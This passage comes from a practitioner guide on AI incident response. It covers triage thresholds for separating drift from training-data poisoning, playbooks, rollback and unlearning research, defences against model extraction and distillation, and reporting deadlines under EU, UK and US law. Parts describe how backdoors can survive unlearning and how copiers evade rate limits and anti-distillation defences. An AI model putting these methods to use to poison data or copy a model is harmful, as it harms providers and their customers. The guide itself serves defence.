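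A quick check can still be worth a short delay. If the avoidable loss shrinks by €10,000 for each day the company waits, then at a probability of 6%, a day's delay costs a little under €600 on average. A one-day check is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 12% chance of clearing the alert and saving the €5,000 call. Tracing the errors to a supplier might take a week, at an average cost of about €4,000, so it would be worth the delay only if it had a better than 80% chance of clearing the alert.

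Few companies have seen enough attacks to measure these percentages, so the investigator should try other plausible values. A starting probability of 1% would rise to 2.9% after the retraining finding, still just above the threshold. A starting probability of 0.5% would rise to only 1.5%, and the investigator would have to wait for the supplier finding before involving the security team. The starting probability will be too low if the company has recorded unexplained incidents as drift.

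### When findings share a cause

As with the signals that favour poisoning, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent both among attacks and among innocent cases. Within each group, knowing one finding must not make another more or less likely.

The retraining and supplier findings probably fail this test. The supplier's records reach the model only when the company retrains it, so any fault in them will appear then, whether it's an honest mistake or an attack. Once the engineers know the errors trace to the supplier, they learn nothing more from the date. They should use the supplier finding's ratio of 8 alone, which gives 14% instead of the table's 33%. The unexplained account would raise that to 62%.

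All three findings could also have one innocent cause. Perhaps the supplier moved to a new delivery system, an engineer created an account for it without recording why, and the first delivery contained garbled labels. If such moves are a common source of supplier errors, an unexplained account is less surprising, and its ratio might fall from 10 to 2, which would make the final probability about 25%.

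These corrections matter a lot to someone deciding whether to accuse the supplier. They don't affect the decision to call the security team, because the company passed the 2.5% threshold on a single finding, before it combined any ratios. Findings can also be stronger together than the product of their ratios suggests. If the unexplained account had edited exactly the records that a removal test identified as the cause, that match would be much harder to explain innocently than either fact alone.

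### Three levels of involvement

Splitting the response into levels lets the company take the cheap steps early. If the only option were a full emergency response that cost €65,000 and avoided €350,000 in losses, the threshold would be about 19%. The supplier finding alone gives a probability of only 14%, so the company might tell nobody until it found the unexplained account.

A short note to the security team might cost €100 and avoid €20,000 in losses by letting an analyst connect the alert with a break-in elsewhere, so it is worth sending if the probability of an attack is above 0.5%. The threshold for the €5,000 joint investigation is 2.5%. Handing over command might cost another €60,000, because normal releases stop and staff leave other work. If it would avoid another €150,000 in losses, its threshold is 40%.

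| Level | Probability | Concrete triggers | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Above 0.5% | A drift alert that engineers can't explain within one working day; a detector alarm about one client's queries | The model team sends a note and keeps the case; security compares it with other alerts |
| Investigate jointly | Above 2.5% | Errors that began at a retraining or data update; a positive removal test; errors that trace to one supplier or group of accounts | Security searches login and access records while the model team tests the model and data |
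| Hand over command | Above 40% | Unexplained write access; altered hashes; linked fraudulent accounts; signs that an attacker is still active | An incident lead from the security team directs the work, and the model team reports to that person |

The concrete triggers matter more in practice than the percentages. An engineer who finds a problem at two in the morning can check whether it's on the list of triggers, but may not be able to estimate a probability. The percentages help earlier, when the company decides which triggers to put at each level.

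The note should be short enough for an engineer to write in ten minutes. It should describe the change, give its start date, list the explanations the team has ruled out, confirm that the team has preserved the evidence, and ask a question that security can answer. For example:

*Since 1 December the retrained fraud model has approved more fraudulent gift-card purchases. The old model does not make these errors. The software release is not the cause. We have copies of the data and both models. Who was able to change the training data in November?*

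Extraction needs its own thresholds, because someone copying a model may collect the most useful answers in the first week. Suppose a €5,000 joint investigation would now prevent only €20,000 in losses. It is then worthwhile only if the probability of extraction is above 25%. In the earlier example with frequent customer evaluations, 15% of the query monitor's alarms were correct, so an alarm alone would justify only a note to security and a question to the client. If the accounts also share a payment card but claim to belong to unrelated companies, the probability rises to about 84%, and the joint investigation is clearly worthwhile.

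### Findings that justify an immediate call

Some findings call for the security team straight away, even if every drift measure is normal and the model's accuracy hasn't changed:

- an account with unexplained write access to training data, model files or a document store;
- a dataset or model file whose hash no longer matches, with no approved change to account for it;
- client accounts under false identities that share a payment card, device or network;
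- deleted logs, or logging that someone switched off without approval;
- an access key in use at a time or place its owner can't explain;
- a credible report from outside, such as another company that has seen the same attacker.

The cost comparison supports this list. An intruder who can write to the training data may also be able to reach cardholders' details. If handing over command would avoid €2 million in total damage, a 3% probability is enough to justify its €60,000 cost. The 25% estimate that allows for a shared innocent cause is well above this, although it is below the 40% threshold for harm to the fraud model alone.

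A change can be unfamiliar to the person who found it without being unexplained. For example, a script that saves a dataset in a different row order will change the dataset's hash, and a colleague may be able to point to the approval within minutes. The engineer should limit the search to a quick look at the change records and one or two questions. If those don't produce an answer, the security team can continue the search. The engineer shouldn't ask the owner of a suspicious account for an explanation, since a guilty owner could destroy evidence.

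These findings also fit the general definition of a security incident. The standard US guide to incident response is the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It uses a legal definition that covers events that actually or imminently endanger information or systems without lawful authority, as well as violations of security or acceptable use policies. Unauthorised write access can therefore be an incident before anyone has changed a record. Copying a model through false accounts can be one too, because it breaks the provider's rules.

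### Who should look at an alert first

Triage is the first sorting of alerts by likely cause and urgency. A company can send every alert to its security team, or have the model team look first and pass on the suspicious ones.

Suppose the payments company gets 200 drift alerts a year, and four of them are caused by attacks. The table uses the costs and percentages from the worked case.

| Rule | Calls per year | Cost of calls | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
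|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security examines every alert | 200 | €1,000,000 | €800,000 | −€200,000 |
| The model team calls if errors began at retraining | 42 | €208,000 | €480,000 | €272,000 |
| The model team calls after two weeks, and only if it finds unexplained write access | 7 | €35,000 | €72,000 | €37,000 |

Sending everything to security catches all four attacks but costs more than it saves. Alert fatigue is also likely, since analysts who see 98 harmless alerts out of 100 may start closing them unread. Waiting for strong evidence keeps the number of calls low, but the delay loses most of the benefit. The middle rule does best, although it misses the four attacks in ten whose errors don't begin at retraining, which the other triggers have to catch. The figures leave out the model team's time, which would make its two rules somewhat more expensive.

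Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning monitors until both false alarms and missed attacks reach an acceptable level. They also advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because staff are limited. So at the payments company, a December drift alert shouldn't delay work on an altered model file reported an hour later.

Security analysts may also lack the knowledge to recognise an attack on a model. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, lists data poisoning among attacks that need not involve malware, a stolen password or a network break-in. Many of these attacks would never set off the usual detection systems. In network traffic, a successful attack on a chatbot can look like an ordinary request and answer. The writers, consultants at Deloitte Italy, give no figures for how often this happens, but their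 reasoning fits the criminal ring's purchases.

NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) says that AI behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque and context-dependent than those of other computer systems, and harder to verify and diagnose. An analyst who is good at tracing stolen passwords may not know whether a change in P(Y|X) is plausible. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments", so companies can't yet rely on a final version.

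The model team has the opposite weakness. Its engineers can run a replay comparison but may not notice that a supplier's account logged in from two countries on the same morning. They may also prefer to attribute a problem to drift, because that reflects less badly on the people who approved the training data.

For a drift alert, the model team should investigate first and inform security within one working day. For suspected extraction, the security team or the staff who handle customer fraud should usually investigate first, because most of the evidence is in account, payment and network records. The model team can help by judging whether the queries would be useful for training a copy of the model.

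### A sample playbook for poisoning

CoSAI's framework contains six playbooks, each a prepared set of steps for one type of incident. But its handling of poisoning shows how a suspicious case can fail to reach the security team.

The framework's summary lists drift under performance failures, and poisoning and extraction under security vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to file a closed case, but the person who receives an alert doesn't yet know which heading applies. If the heading decides which team gets the case, poisoning that looks like drift will go to the performance team and may stay there. The framework's initial triage instructions have a similar problem, because responders must classify an incident using a longer list of attack categories that has no entry for drift or an accidental pipeline fault.

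The sample playbook for training data poisoning has two working steps:

1. An automated scan checks the training data for shifts in distribution and abnormal labels.
2. A person compares the results with known poisoning patterns, reviews the anomaly scores and confirms how likely poisoning is.

The playbook then ends, whatever the reviewer has found. It has no branch for drift, so if Christmas shopping shifts the data distribution, the reviewer has no instruction to look for a seasonal cause. It also has no step for alerting the security team, even if the reviewer is certain that someone poisoned the data.

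In fairness, CoSAI labels the playbook as one for detection. Its format, an open standard called CACAO, has separate types for notification and mitigation and allows one playbook to start another, so a company could add the missing steps in a second playbook. But the sample library has no such playbook for poisoned training data. Four of the other five samples, including those for prompt injection and false entries in an agent's memory, do alert a security team. The fifth, for false tags in a retrieval system, alerts the staff who check the tags and records the attempt in the security event system.

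The framework's poisoning playbook has only detection methods, although CoSAI (2025) said when announcing the framework that every playbook also had triage criteria, containment steps and recovery procedures. The framework has no playbook for drift, though it advises organisations to keep one.

The payments company could repair the sample with a few additions:

1. Preserve the evidence, then run the scan and a replay comparison.
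2. Check for any finding that justifies an immediate call. If there is one, hand over command.
3. If evidence supports an ordinary cause, record it and return the case to the model team.
4. If nobody has found a cause within one working day, inform security.
5. If a joint-investigation trigger applies, bring in security at once, even if the working day isn't over.
6. Close the case only after someone has recorded the cause, or recorded it as unknown.

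The framework's sample responsibility table has a similar gap. It assigns five activities to four roles: an incident commander, an AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff. The engineer carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it, while the commander is only consulted. The table has no column for the security team and no row for deciding when to call it. The commander might come from the security team, but the table doesn't specify this. CoSAI presents the table as an example to adapt, so organisations can easily fix the omission, but a company that copied the table unchanged would have no agreed role for security.

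A second table in the framework includes security operations staff but no AI engineer, and it covers writing and maintaining playbooks. Product managers are accountable for defining a playbook's severity and priority, and security operations staff do the work. Neither table shows how an AI engineer and a security analyst should divide the work on a live case, which is surprising because CoSAI recommends including both in the response team. In an appendix, CoSAI suggests measuring how clear the escalation criteria are, but the framework gives no criteria for passing a drift case to security.

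### Incident criteria and authority

NIST's general guide is more useful on authority, though it has no procedure for telling drift from poisoning. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often for a fixed publication to cover. They distinguish an adverse event, any event with a negative consequence, from an incident, which meets the organisation's own criteria. They note that an anomaly can have a harmless or malicious cause, and that whoever applies the criteria should also consider known false alarms.

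A drift alert therefore starts as a possible adverse event and becomes an incident only if it meets the criteria. Incident handlers, who usually belong to the security team or an outside provider, verify whether it does. The guide thus supports calling them early, since the model team doesn't have to prove an attack first.

The guide recommends basing triage and escalation on risk factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on its functions and data, and how easily the organisation could recover. It gives no numerical threshold, but it says an organisation can use a standard method of calculating risk to set its escalation criteria. The C ÷ L threshold is one simple example.

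Meghnagi and colleagues describe another, from the security organisation OWASP. It scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five areas: the AI's performance, data and intellectual property, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort needed for repair. The highest score becomes the overall severity. This suits a backdoor, which might score 1 for performance and 4 for finance, because an average would understate the danger. But severity measures only how bad an attack would be. Escalating on severity alone would mean treating every drift alert from an important model as an emergency, so an organisation also needs an estimate of p.

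Nelson and colleagues distinguish between escalating an incident, which generally means giving it more staff or time, and elevating it, which means involving more senior managers. A joint investigation is an escalation. The company may also need to elevate the case if someone proposes switching off the fraud model during the busiest shopping week of the year.

### Who should decide what

Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody responds if the organisation hasn't settled their roles. The division below assigns each decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge or bears the consequences.

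| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an ordinary cause explains the change | Model team | It knows the data, the releases and the tests |
| Whether to call security | Any engineer who sees a trigger | Waiting for a manager's approval adds delay |
| Whether the case is a security incident | Security team | It applies the same criteria across the company |
| Whether to pause retraining | Model team; the incident lead after a handover | A pause is usually cheap and easy to reverse |
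| Whether to take the model out of service | A senior manager named in advance, on the incident lead's advice | The company could lose sales or approve more fraud |
| Whether and when to notify authorities or customers | Legal staff, with facts from both teams | Legal deadlines may apply |
| Whether to close a joint case as drift | Model team and security team together | Each can see evidence that the other may miss |

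The incident policy should name the people who can shut down a system, as Nelson and colleagues recommend, and give a deputy for each. Otherwise, an incident lead might lose time during an attack looking for someone with the authority to act. The policy can also let the incident lead shut the model down alone if neither the named person nor their deputy answers within, say, 15 minutes.

The two teams may disagree about the cause. Suppose the model team puts the probability of poisoning at 5% and the security team puts it at 60%. They can continue the joint investigation without agreeing, because both estimates are above the 2.5% threshold for it. But the 40% threshold for handing over command falls between their estimates, so they should look for the finding that explains the difference and choose a test that could settle it. If the delay would be harmful, the incident lead should decide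 and record both estimates.

If the evidence points to someone on the model team, the engineer who finds it should report it directly to security without telling colleagues, for the reason the ByteDance case illustrates. The security team should then have someone outside the model team repeat any important tests. Human resources may also need to be involved.

A small company may have no security team. Nelson and colleagues describe outside providers that companies can hire on contract or call when needed. The contract should state what the provider may do on its own, such as disabling an account at night. It should also explicitly cover AI incidents, so that the company doesn't have to settle whether the provider handles them when it first calls about a poisoned model.

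## Containing and repairing the damage

A company can start containing the damage before it knows whether the cause is drift or an attack, as long as the measures are easy to undo. Permanent repairs, such as deleting records or rebuilding the model, should wait until the investigator has evidence of the cause.

### Measures that are safe while the cause is uncertain

| Measure | Benefit if the data were poisoned | Cost if the cause is drift |
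|---|---|---|
| Stop taking training data from the suspect source | No more altered records reach the next model | The next model learns less about recent changes |
| Serve an earlier model | Customers stop receiving scores from the damaged model | The older model fits current data worse |
| Send risky decisions to people | Reviewers can catch frauds the model would approve | Staff time, and delays for honest customers |

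Engineers should hold the suspect source's new records in a separate store instead of deleting them. If the records turn out to be sound, the company can add them back and has lost only time. A pause of a few days does little harm, but a long one can itself cause drift. For example, if the source supplies most of the company's Portuguese transactions, a model retrained without it will gradually get worse at judging Portuguese shoppers.

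The cost of serving an older model depends on how much the world has changed since its training. Suppose the payments company's older model would let through an extra €2,000 of fraud a day if the new model is sound, but would save €10,000 a day if the new model is poisoned. Going back to the older model is worthwhile if the probability of poisoning is above 2,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 17%. If the older model was not trained on this year's Christmas shopping and would cost €15,000 a day instead of €2,000, the threshold rises to 60%. The company can reduce the cost by using the older model only for gift-card purchases, where the errors occur. It also has to restore the software that prepares the older model's inputs, or the model may receive amounts in the wrong unit.

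Human review takes a lot of time unless the company selects cases carefully. In December, the company handles about 2,000 large gift-card purchases a day. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 100 hours, or a full working day for about 13 people. If the old and new models disagree on 6% of them, reviewers could check those 120 in six hours, then check a small random sample of the rest. Reviewers should decide on each purchase before they see the model's score, because the score may influence them.

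For other kinds of system, CoSAI suggests quarantining a chatbot's data sources or disabling an agent's tools. A chatbot that loses access to the refund policy may be unable to answer refund questions, so the company should direct customers with those questions to staff.

### Three ways to repair a poisoned model

Once the investigator has shown that particular records caused the damage, the company can permanently return to an earlier model, retrain on cleaned data, or try unlearning. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove the effect of chosen records without retraining it from scratch.

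| Repair | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A saved model from before the poisoning | The model is out of date, or the poisoning began earlier than anyone thought |
| Retraining on cleaned data | The training data, and a list of the poisoned records | Poisoned records that nobody found go into the new model |
| Unlearning | The model's weights, and usually a list of the poisoned records | The model looks repaired but still does what the attacker wanted |

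*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and GPT-2, a small language model, trained to judge 25,000 film reviews. Poisoned records made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data in the main tests.

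No unlearning method removed every kind of poison. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. The best unlearning method, which continued training on the clean pictures, brought accuracy back to 86.7%. Two others left the classifier with 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing among its ten categories.

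Even when overall accuracy was good, the best method in that test typically failed against targeted poison, which makes a model misclassify particular inputs. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could therefore return a model to service with the attack still working. Results also differed between the two models, so success on one kind of task is weak evidence of success on another.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned records move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary records, and they move the weights in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. Their experiments supported both ideas, but used much simpler models, which may not behave like large ones.

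Later work gives little reason to rely on unlearning alone. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning against false labels and backdoors and found that its success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) showed that an attacker can design a backdoor that becomes stronger after the operator unlearns certain clean records. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose use of the term "unlearning", considers poisoning a particularly informative test of unlearning because it shows whether the model's behaviour has changed.

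Retraining can also fail if the investigator has found only some of the poison. In experiments for *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then retrained without 80% of the manipulated records. The remaining 20% preserved the harmful effects. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method that weakens the parts of a model most closely tied to the unwanted records, removed one simple backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated records identified. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) adapted this method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method was among the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success against one backdoor doesn't mean it works against poisoning in general.

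The payments company should retrain its fraud model, since the model takes little compute to train. It should leave the 3,000 known purchases out of the training data, along with other purchases from accounts linked to the ring. Unlearning makes more sense as a stopgap for a large model that would take months to retrain, with people reviewing risky decisions in the meantime.

For a poisoned document store, CoSAI recommends removing the data and rebuilding the embeddings. Otherwise, the search index may still return the text of a deleted document. Engineers should also clear any saved answers and agent notes that repeat the false information.

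### Choosing a clean restore point

A restore point is a saved version of the model or data that the company trusts enough to start from. If nobody knows when the poisoning began, the investigator can look for the earliest time the attacker could have added records and the first model version that shows the harmful behaviour.

Suppose the payments company saves a model every month and tests each version on the 200 confirmed frauds that match the ring's pattern. It also measures accuracy on checked December transactions. The figures are invented.

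| Model version | Ring-pattern frauds missed | Accuracy on December transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 14% | 90% |
| 1 October | 15% | 92% |
| 1 November | 31% | 93% |
| 1 December | 60% | 94% |

The December model is the most accurate overall, but also the most badly poisoned. The November model is already affected. The difference between September and October is well within sampling error. If the ring opened its first account on 2 October, the 1 October model is the best restore point. If a device or payment card links the ring to an account opened on 20 September, the September model is safer, though its accuracy is another two points lower.

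The poisoning must have started before the first affected model was trained, but it may have started much earlier. An attacker may have added records for months before there were enough to change the model's behaviour. The October model might therefore be safe to use even though October's training data already contains some poisoned records. The company should choose separate restore points for the model and the data.

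If the investigator doesn't know the trigger, testing old versions won't date the attack, and only the access records can help. Suppose an unexplained account gained write access on 3 August, but the log of its edits begins on 1 September. The company should treat everything the account could have changed since 3 August as suspect. If the date of access is also unknown, the company can't assume that data from any date is safe, but it can select data by source and retrain only on transactions it can check against its payment ledger and the banks' dispute files.

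Before using a restore point, engineers should compare its hash with one recorded when the restore point was created and stored where the attacker could not access it. They can then add newer records from verified sources, so the repaired model is trained on recent shopping data without the suspect records.

### Slowing down model extraction

For extraction, the aim is to stop the copier from collecting more answers. The provider can't recall the answers already collected, even if it bans every account. It can demand that a known copier delete them, but it may have no way to check that they were deleted. The payments company can also retrain its fraud model and change its decision thresholds so that the copy becomes less accurate. This only partly works because a new model trained on similar data will make many of the same decisions.

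| Measure | Effect on a copier | Cost to honest customers | How a copier may get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slower collection from each account | Shops may reach the limit during a sale | Use more accounts |
| Identity checks | New accounts cost more to open | Paperwork and delays | Go through a reseller or use stolen identities |
| Account bans | Known accounts stop at once | A mistaken ban interrupts a business | Move to accounts the provider hasn't found |
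| Less detailed output | Each answer teaches the copy less | Customers lose probabilities or explanations they need | Train on the simpler answers |
| Output changes that hinder distillation | Answers are worse training material | Answers may be worse for everyone | Clean the answers or train the copy further |

A rate limit does less harm if it is based on each customer's real business. Suppose a suspect client sends the payments company 10,000 transactions a day, but only 500 lead to a payment. Limiting requests to twice the number of payments would cut the client's requests by 90%. An honest shop with 500 payments and 600 requests a day would stay under the limit. The company would have to raise the limit for shops with many abandoned or declined purchases.

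Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that many language model providers have restricted access to word probabilities, and that OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full reasoning. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that such summaries can still be used to train a copy about as well as the full reasoning. Their copies had at most 3 billion parameters and they tested only mathematics, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

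Removing more information would also hurt honest users. Javaheri and colleagues point out that leaving steps out of a proof harms a mathematician as well as someone trying to copy the model. They consider restrictions more reasonable in a single dangerous field, such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic's safeguards on requests to Claude Fable 5 reportedly stopped one attempt to copy the model's ability.

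### Changing answers to hinder distillation

Some defences alter the model's answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how a language model picks its next word, favouring words that are already likely but would make a copy trained on them perform worse. It uses a small model as a stand-in for the copy to estimate which words those are.

This defence also makes the original model worse. Libon and colleagues report that it lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original's by 20%. They also found that just cleaning up the collected answers restored much of the copy's accuracy. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, mild versions of the defence stopped helping after the copier trained the copy further.

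Another approach is to rewrite the model's reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this cut copies' scores on a general knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing. But a low score for the copy is not enough to justify this defence. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure whether the altered reasoning is still fluent and useful to honest users.

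Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, tried to avoid this trade-off with a method published in May. It leaves the model alone and controls the random numbers used to generate each answer:

1. The provider sorts questions into groups with similar meanings.
2. For each account, it counts how many questions the account has asked in each group.
3. It derives the random numbers from the group and the count.

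An account's first and second questions in a group get different random numbers, so a customer with one account sees the usual variety of answers. But if 50 accounts each ask their first question in the same group, all 50 get the same random numbers. The answers they receive will tend to be alike, so someone using all 50 accounts to copy the model gets less variety to learn from.

In the simplest case, every request is the same and K accounts each collect T answers. With ordinary sampling, the upper limit on the gap between a copy's errors in training and on new cases shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(KT), but with the defence it shrinks only in proportion to 1 ÷ √T, because the other accounts receive duplicates. If 50 accounts collect 20,000 answers each, the defence makes the million answers only as useful as 20,000, and the limit is about seven times higher.

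Diao and colleagues also tested the method on language models. They asked a large model mathematics and programming questions in ten different wordings, then trained smaller models on the answers.

| Test | Copy | Before copying | After copying, no defence | After copying, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, school maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
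| MATH, harder maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, harder maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval, programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence reduced every copy's gain, but the copies still kept 56% to 81% of it. They were tested straight after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the reduction would survive the further training that defeated mild antidistillation sampling.

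The method assumes that the copier spreads similar questions across many accounts and that the provider recognises they are similar. For varied questions, the mathematical guarantee is strong only if the copier has far more accounts than question groups. A copier who worked out the groups could send similar questions through one account, or reword them so that they fall into different groups. Honest organisations with several accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them approved access without the defence.

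The payments company can't use this method, because its fraud model involves no randomness. The advantage for a chatbot provider is that it doesn't have to identify the copier first.

### Blocking at once or watching longer

Blocking a suspect account right away stops it from collecting more answers but warns the copier. Watching it for longer may reveal other accounts, but the copier keeps collecting answers in the meantime. If the payments company has identified 12 of the 40 linked client accounts and each account sends 500 requests a day, blocking the 12 would stop 6,000 requests a day and leave 14,000 from the other 28.

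If the company instead watches for three days, it gives away another 18,000 answers through the known accounts. If watching reveals the other 28 accounts, the company can stop an extra 14,000 requests a day, which makes up for those answers in less than two days. Waiting does more harm than good if the copier already has enough answers or can replace the accounts overnight. The company should therefore search its existing payment, device and network records first, since they may reveal the links between accounts without further delay.

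The incident lead should make the decision, with advice from legal staff and the people who manage the client accounts. A decision to watch should have a written purpose, an end date and a maximum number of further requests. Slowing the accounts at random can test whether they are connected, but it delays honest customers.

The company should rarely keep watching an intruder who can alter training data, reach customers' personal information or use a stolen access key. It should copy the evidence and cut off access immediately, because another day of access could do much more harm than finding another account is worth.

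Some of the blocked customers will be innocent. Query monitors raise many false alarms, so an alarm alone shouldn't lead to a ban. A shop that loses its fraud scores may have to stop selling or accept payments unchecked. The company should offer a quick appeal:

- The notice names the rule the customer may have broken and a person to contact, without revealing exactly how the company detected the activity.
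- The customer can send order records, a description of its software or the dates of a planned evaluation.
- Someone who didn't make the original decision reviews the case within one working day.
- During the review, the customer can still score transactions that lead to real payments, unless it poses a direct threat to other customers.
- If the customer was innocent, the company restores its account and records the false alarm, so that it can correct the detector.

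A customer can't appeal if the provider secretly gives it worse answers.

### Tests for closing the incident

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria and approvals agreed in advance. The payments company might send 5% of its transactions to the repaired model, then 25%, then all of them, and go back to the restore point if a test fails.

| Test | Evidence that the company can close the case |
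|---|---|
| Trusted test set | Accuracy is within an agreed margin of the last clean model on old cases, and at least as good on recent ones, including for small groups of customers |
| Known trigger | The attacker's pattern no longer has more effect than it does on a model that was never poisoned |
| Access | Old keys and accounts fail when someone tries them, and the route by which the records entered is closed |
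| Monitors | Their reference data come from checked periods and exclude the suspect records |
| Extraction | The linked accounts remain blocked, and similar traffic hasn't moved to other accounts |

In the trigger test, the repaired fraud model should miss about 15% of frauds in the ring's pattern, as the October model did. Engineers need fresh examples for this test, because a model trained on the original 200 with corrected labels may have memorised them. If a clean model never shows the backdoor behaviour, 300 independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the trigger works less than about 1% of the time. These tests cover only the known trigger, so the model could still respond to another that nobody has found.

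Changing passwords wouldn't keep the ring's data out of the training set, because the ring used ordinary customer accounts. The company could keep purchases from new accounts out of the training data for 90 days and limit how many records any group of linked accounts can contribute. The model would then learn about new customers more slowly, so the company should check that its accuracy for them doesn't suffer.

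Engineers should reset the monitors only after checking that the new reference data contain none of the ring's purchases. They should also keep an older baseline to detect slow changes, and measure the false-alarm rate again.

Because cardholders report fraud late, the company should keep the extra monitoring for at least 60 days after the repaired model takes over all transactions. If the cause turns out to be drift, the company can return the quarantined records to the training data, retrain, and end the extra human review as soon as the new model passes testing on recent cases.

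## Reporting to national authorities and sharing information

An organisation may have to notify a national authority of an AI incident within a day, often before the investigator knows the cause. The laws that set these deadlines rarely mention data poisoning or model extraction. Whether an organisation has to report usually depends on the harm, its sector, and whether someone breached the security of a computer system or personal data.

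Two organisations with the same technical problem can therefore have different duties. If an intruder alters the training data of a bank's fraud model, the bank may have only four hours to notify its supervisor once it classifies the incident as major. A music service whose recommendation data is altered in the same way may not have to notify anyone unless the records contain personal data. Ordinary drift can be reportable if it injures a patient, while an attack that copies a valuable model through millions of queries may not be.

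### The main deadlines

The table covers an incident that is discovered in December 2026. It leaves out many national and sector rules, and legal staff should check the current text of any law before relying on it.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably no practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
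| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | In force |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Significant incident at an essential or important organisation | National incident response team or authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | In force through national laws |
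| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Major computer-related incident at a financial company | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness | In force |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited weakness or severe security incident in a digital product | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours | In force for reporting since 11 September 2026 |
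| EU Medical Device Regulation | A device incident that led, or might lead, to serious harm | National authority for medical devices | 15 days; 10 for death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a serious public health threat | In force |
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Final rule still pending in October; effect expected in early 2027 |
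| US SEC disclosure rule | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | In force |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident with a frontier model | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
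| UK Cyber Security and Resilience legislation | Significant incident at an essential service, data centre or IT service provider | Sector regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Introduced in November 2025; the new deadlines depend on further regulations |

Until the new UK deadlines take effect, the UK's network security regulations of 2018 give the organisations they cover 72 hours.

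The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. A company that sells a security camera with a built-in AI model might have to report the incident if an attacker put a backdoor in a model update. An AI service that customers reach only through a website is usually outside the act, though NIS2 may cover it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

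### When the AI Act's incident duty begins

Article 73 applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. It covers only high-risk systems, which are either safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts, or systems for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

The date from which Article 73 applies is hard to establish. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, which on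 a literal reading includes Article 73.

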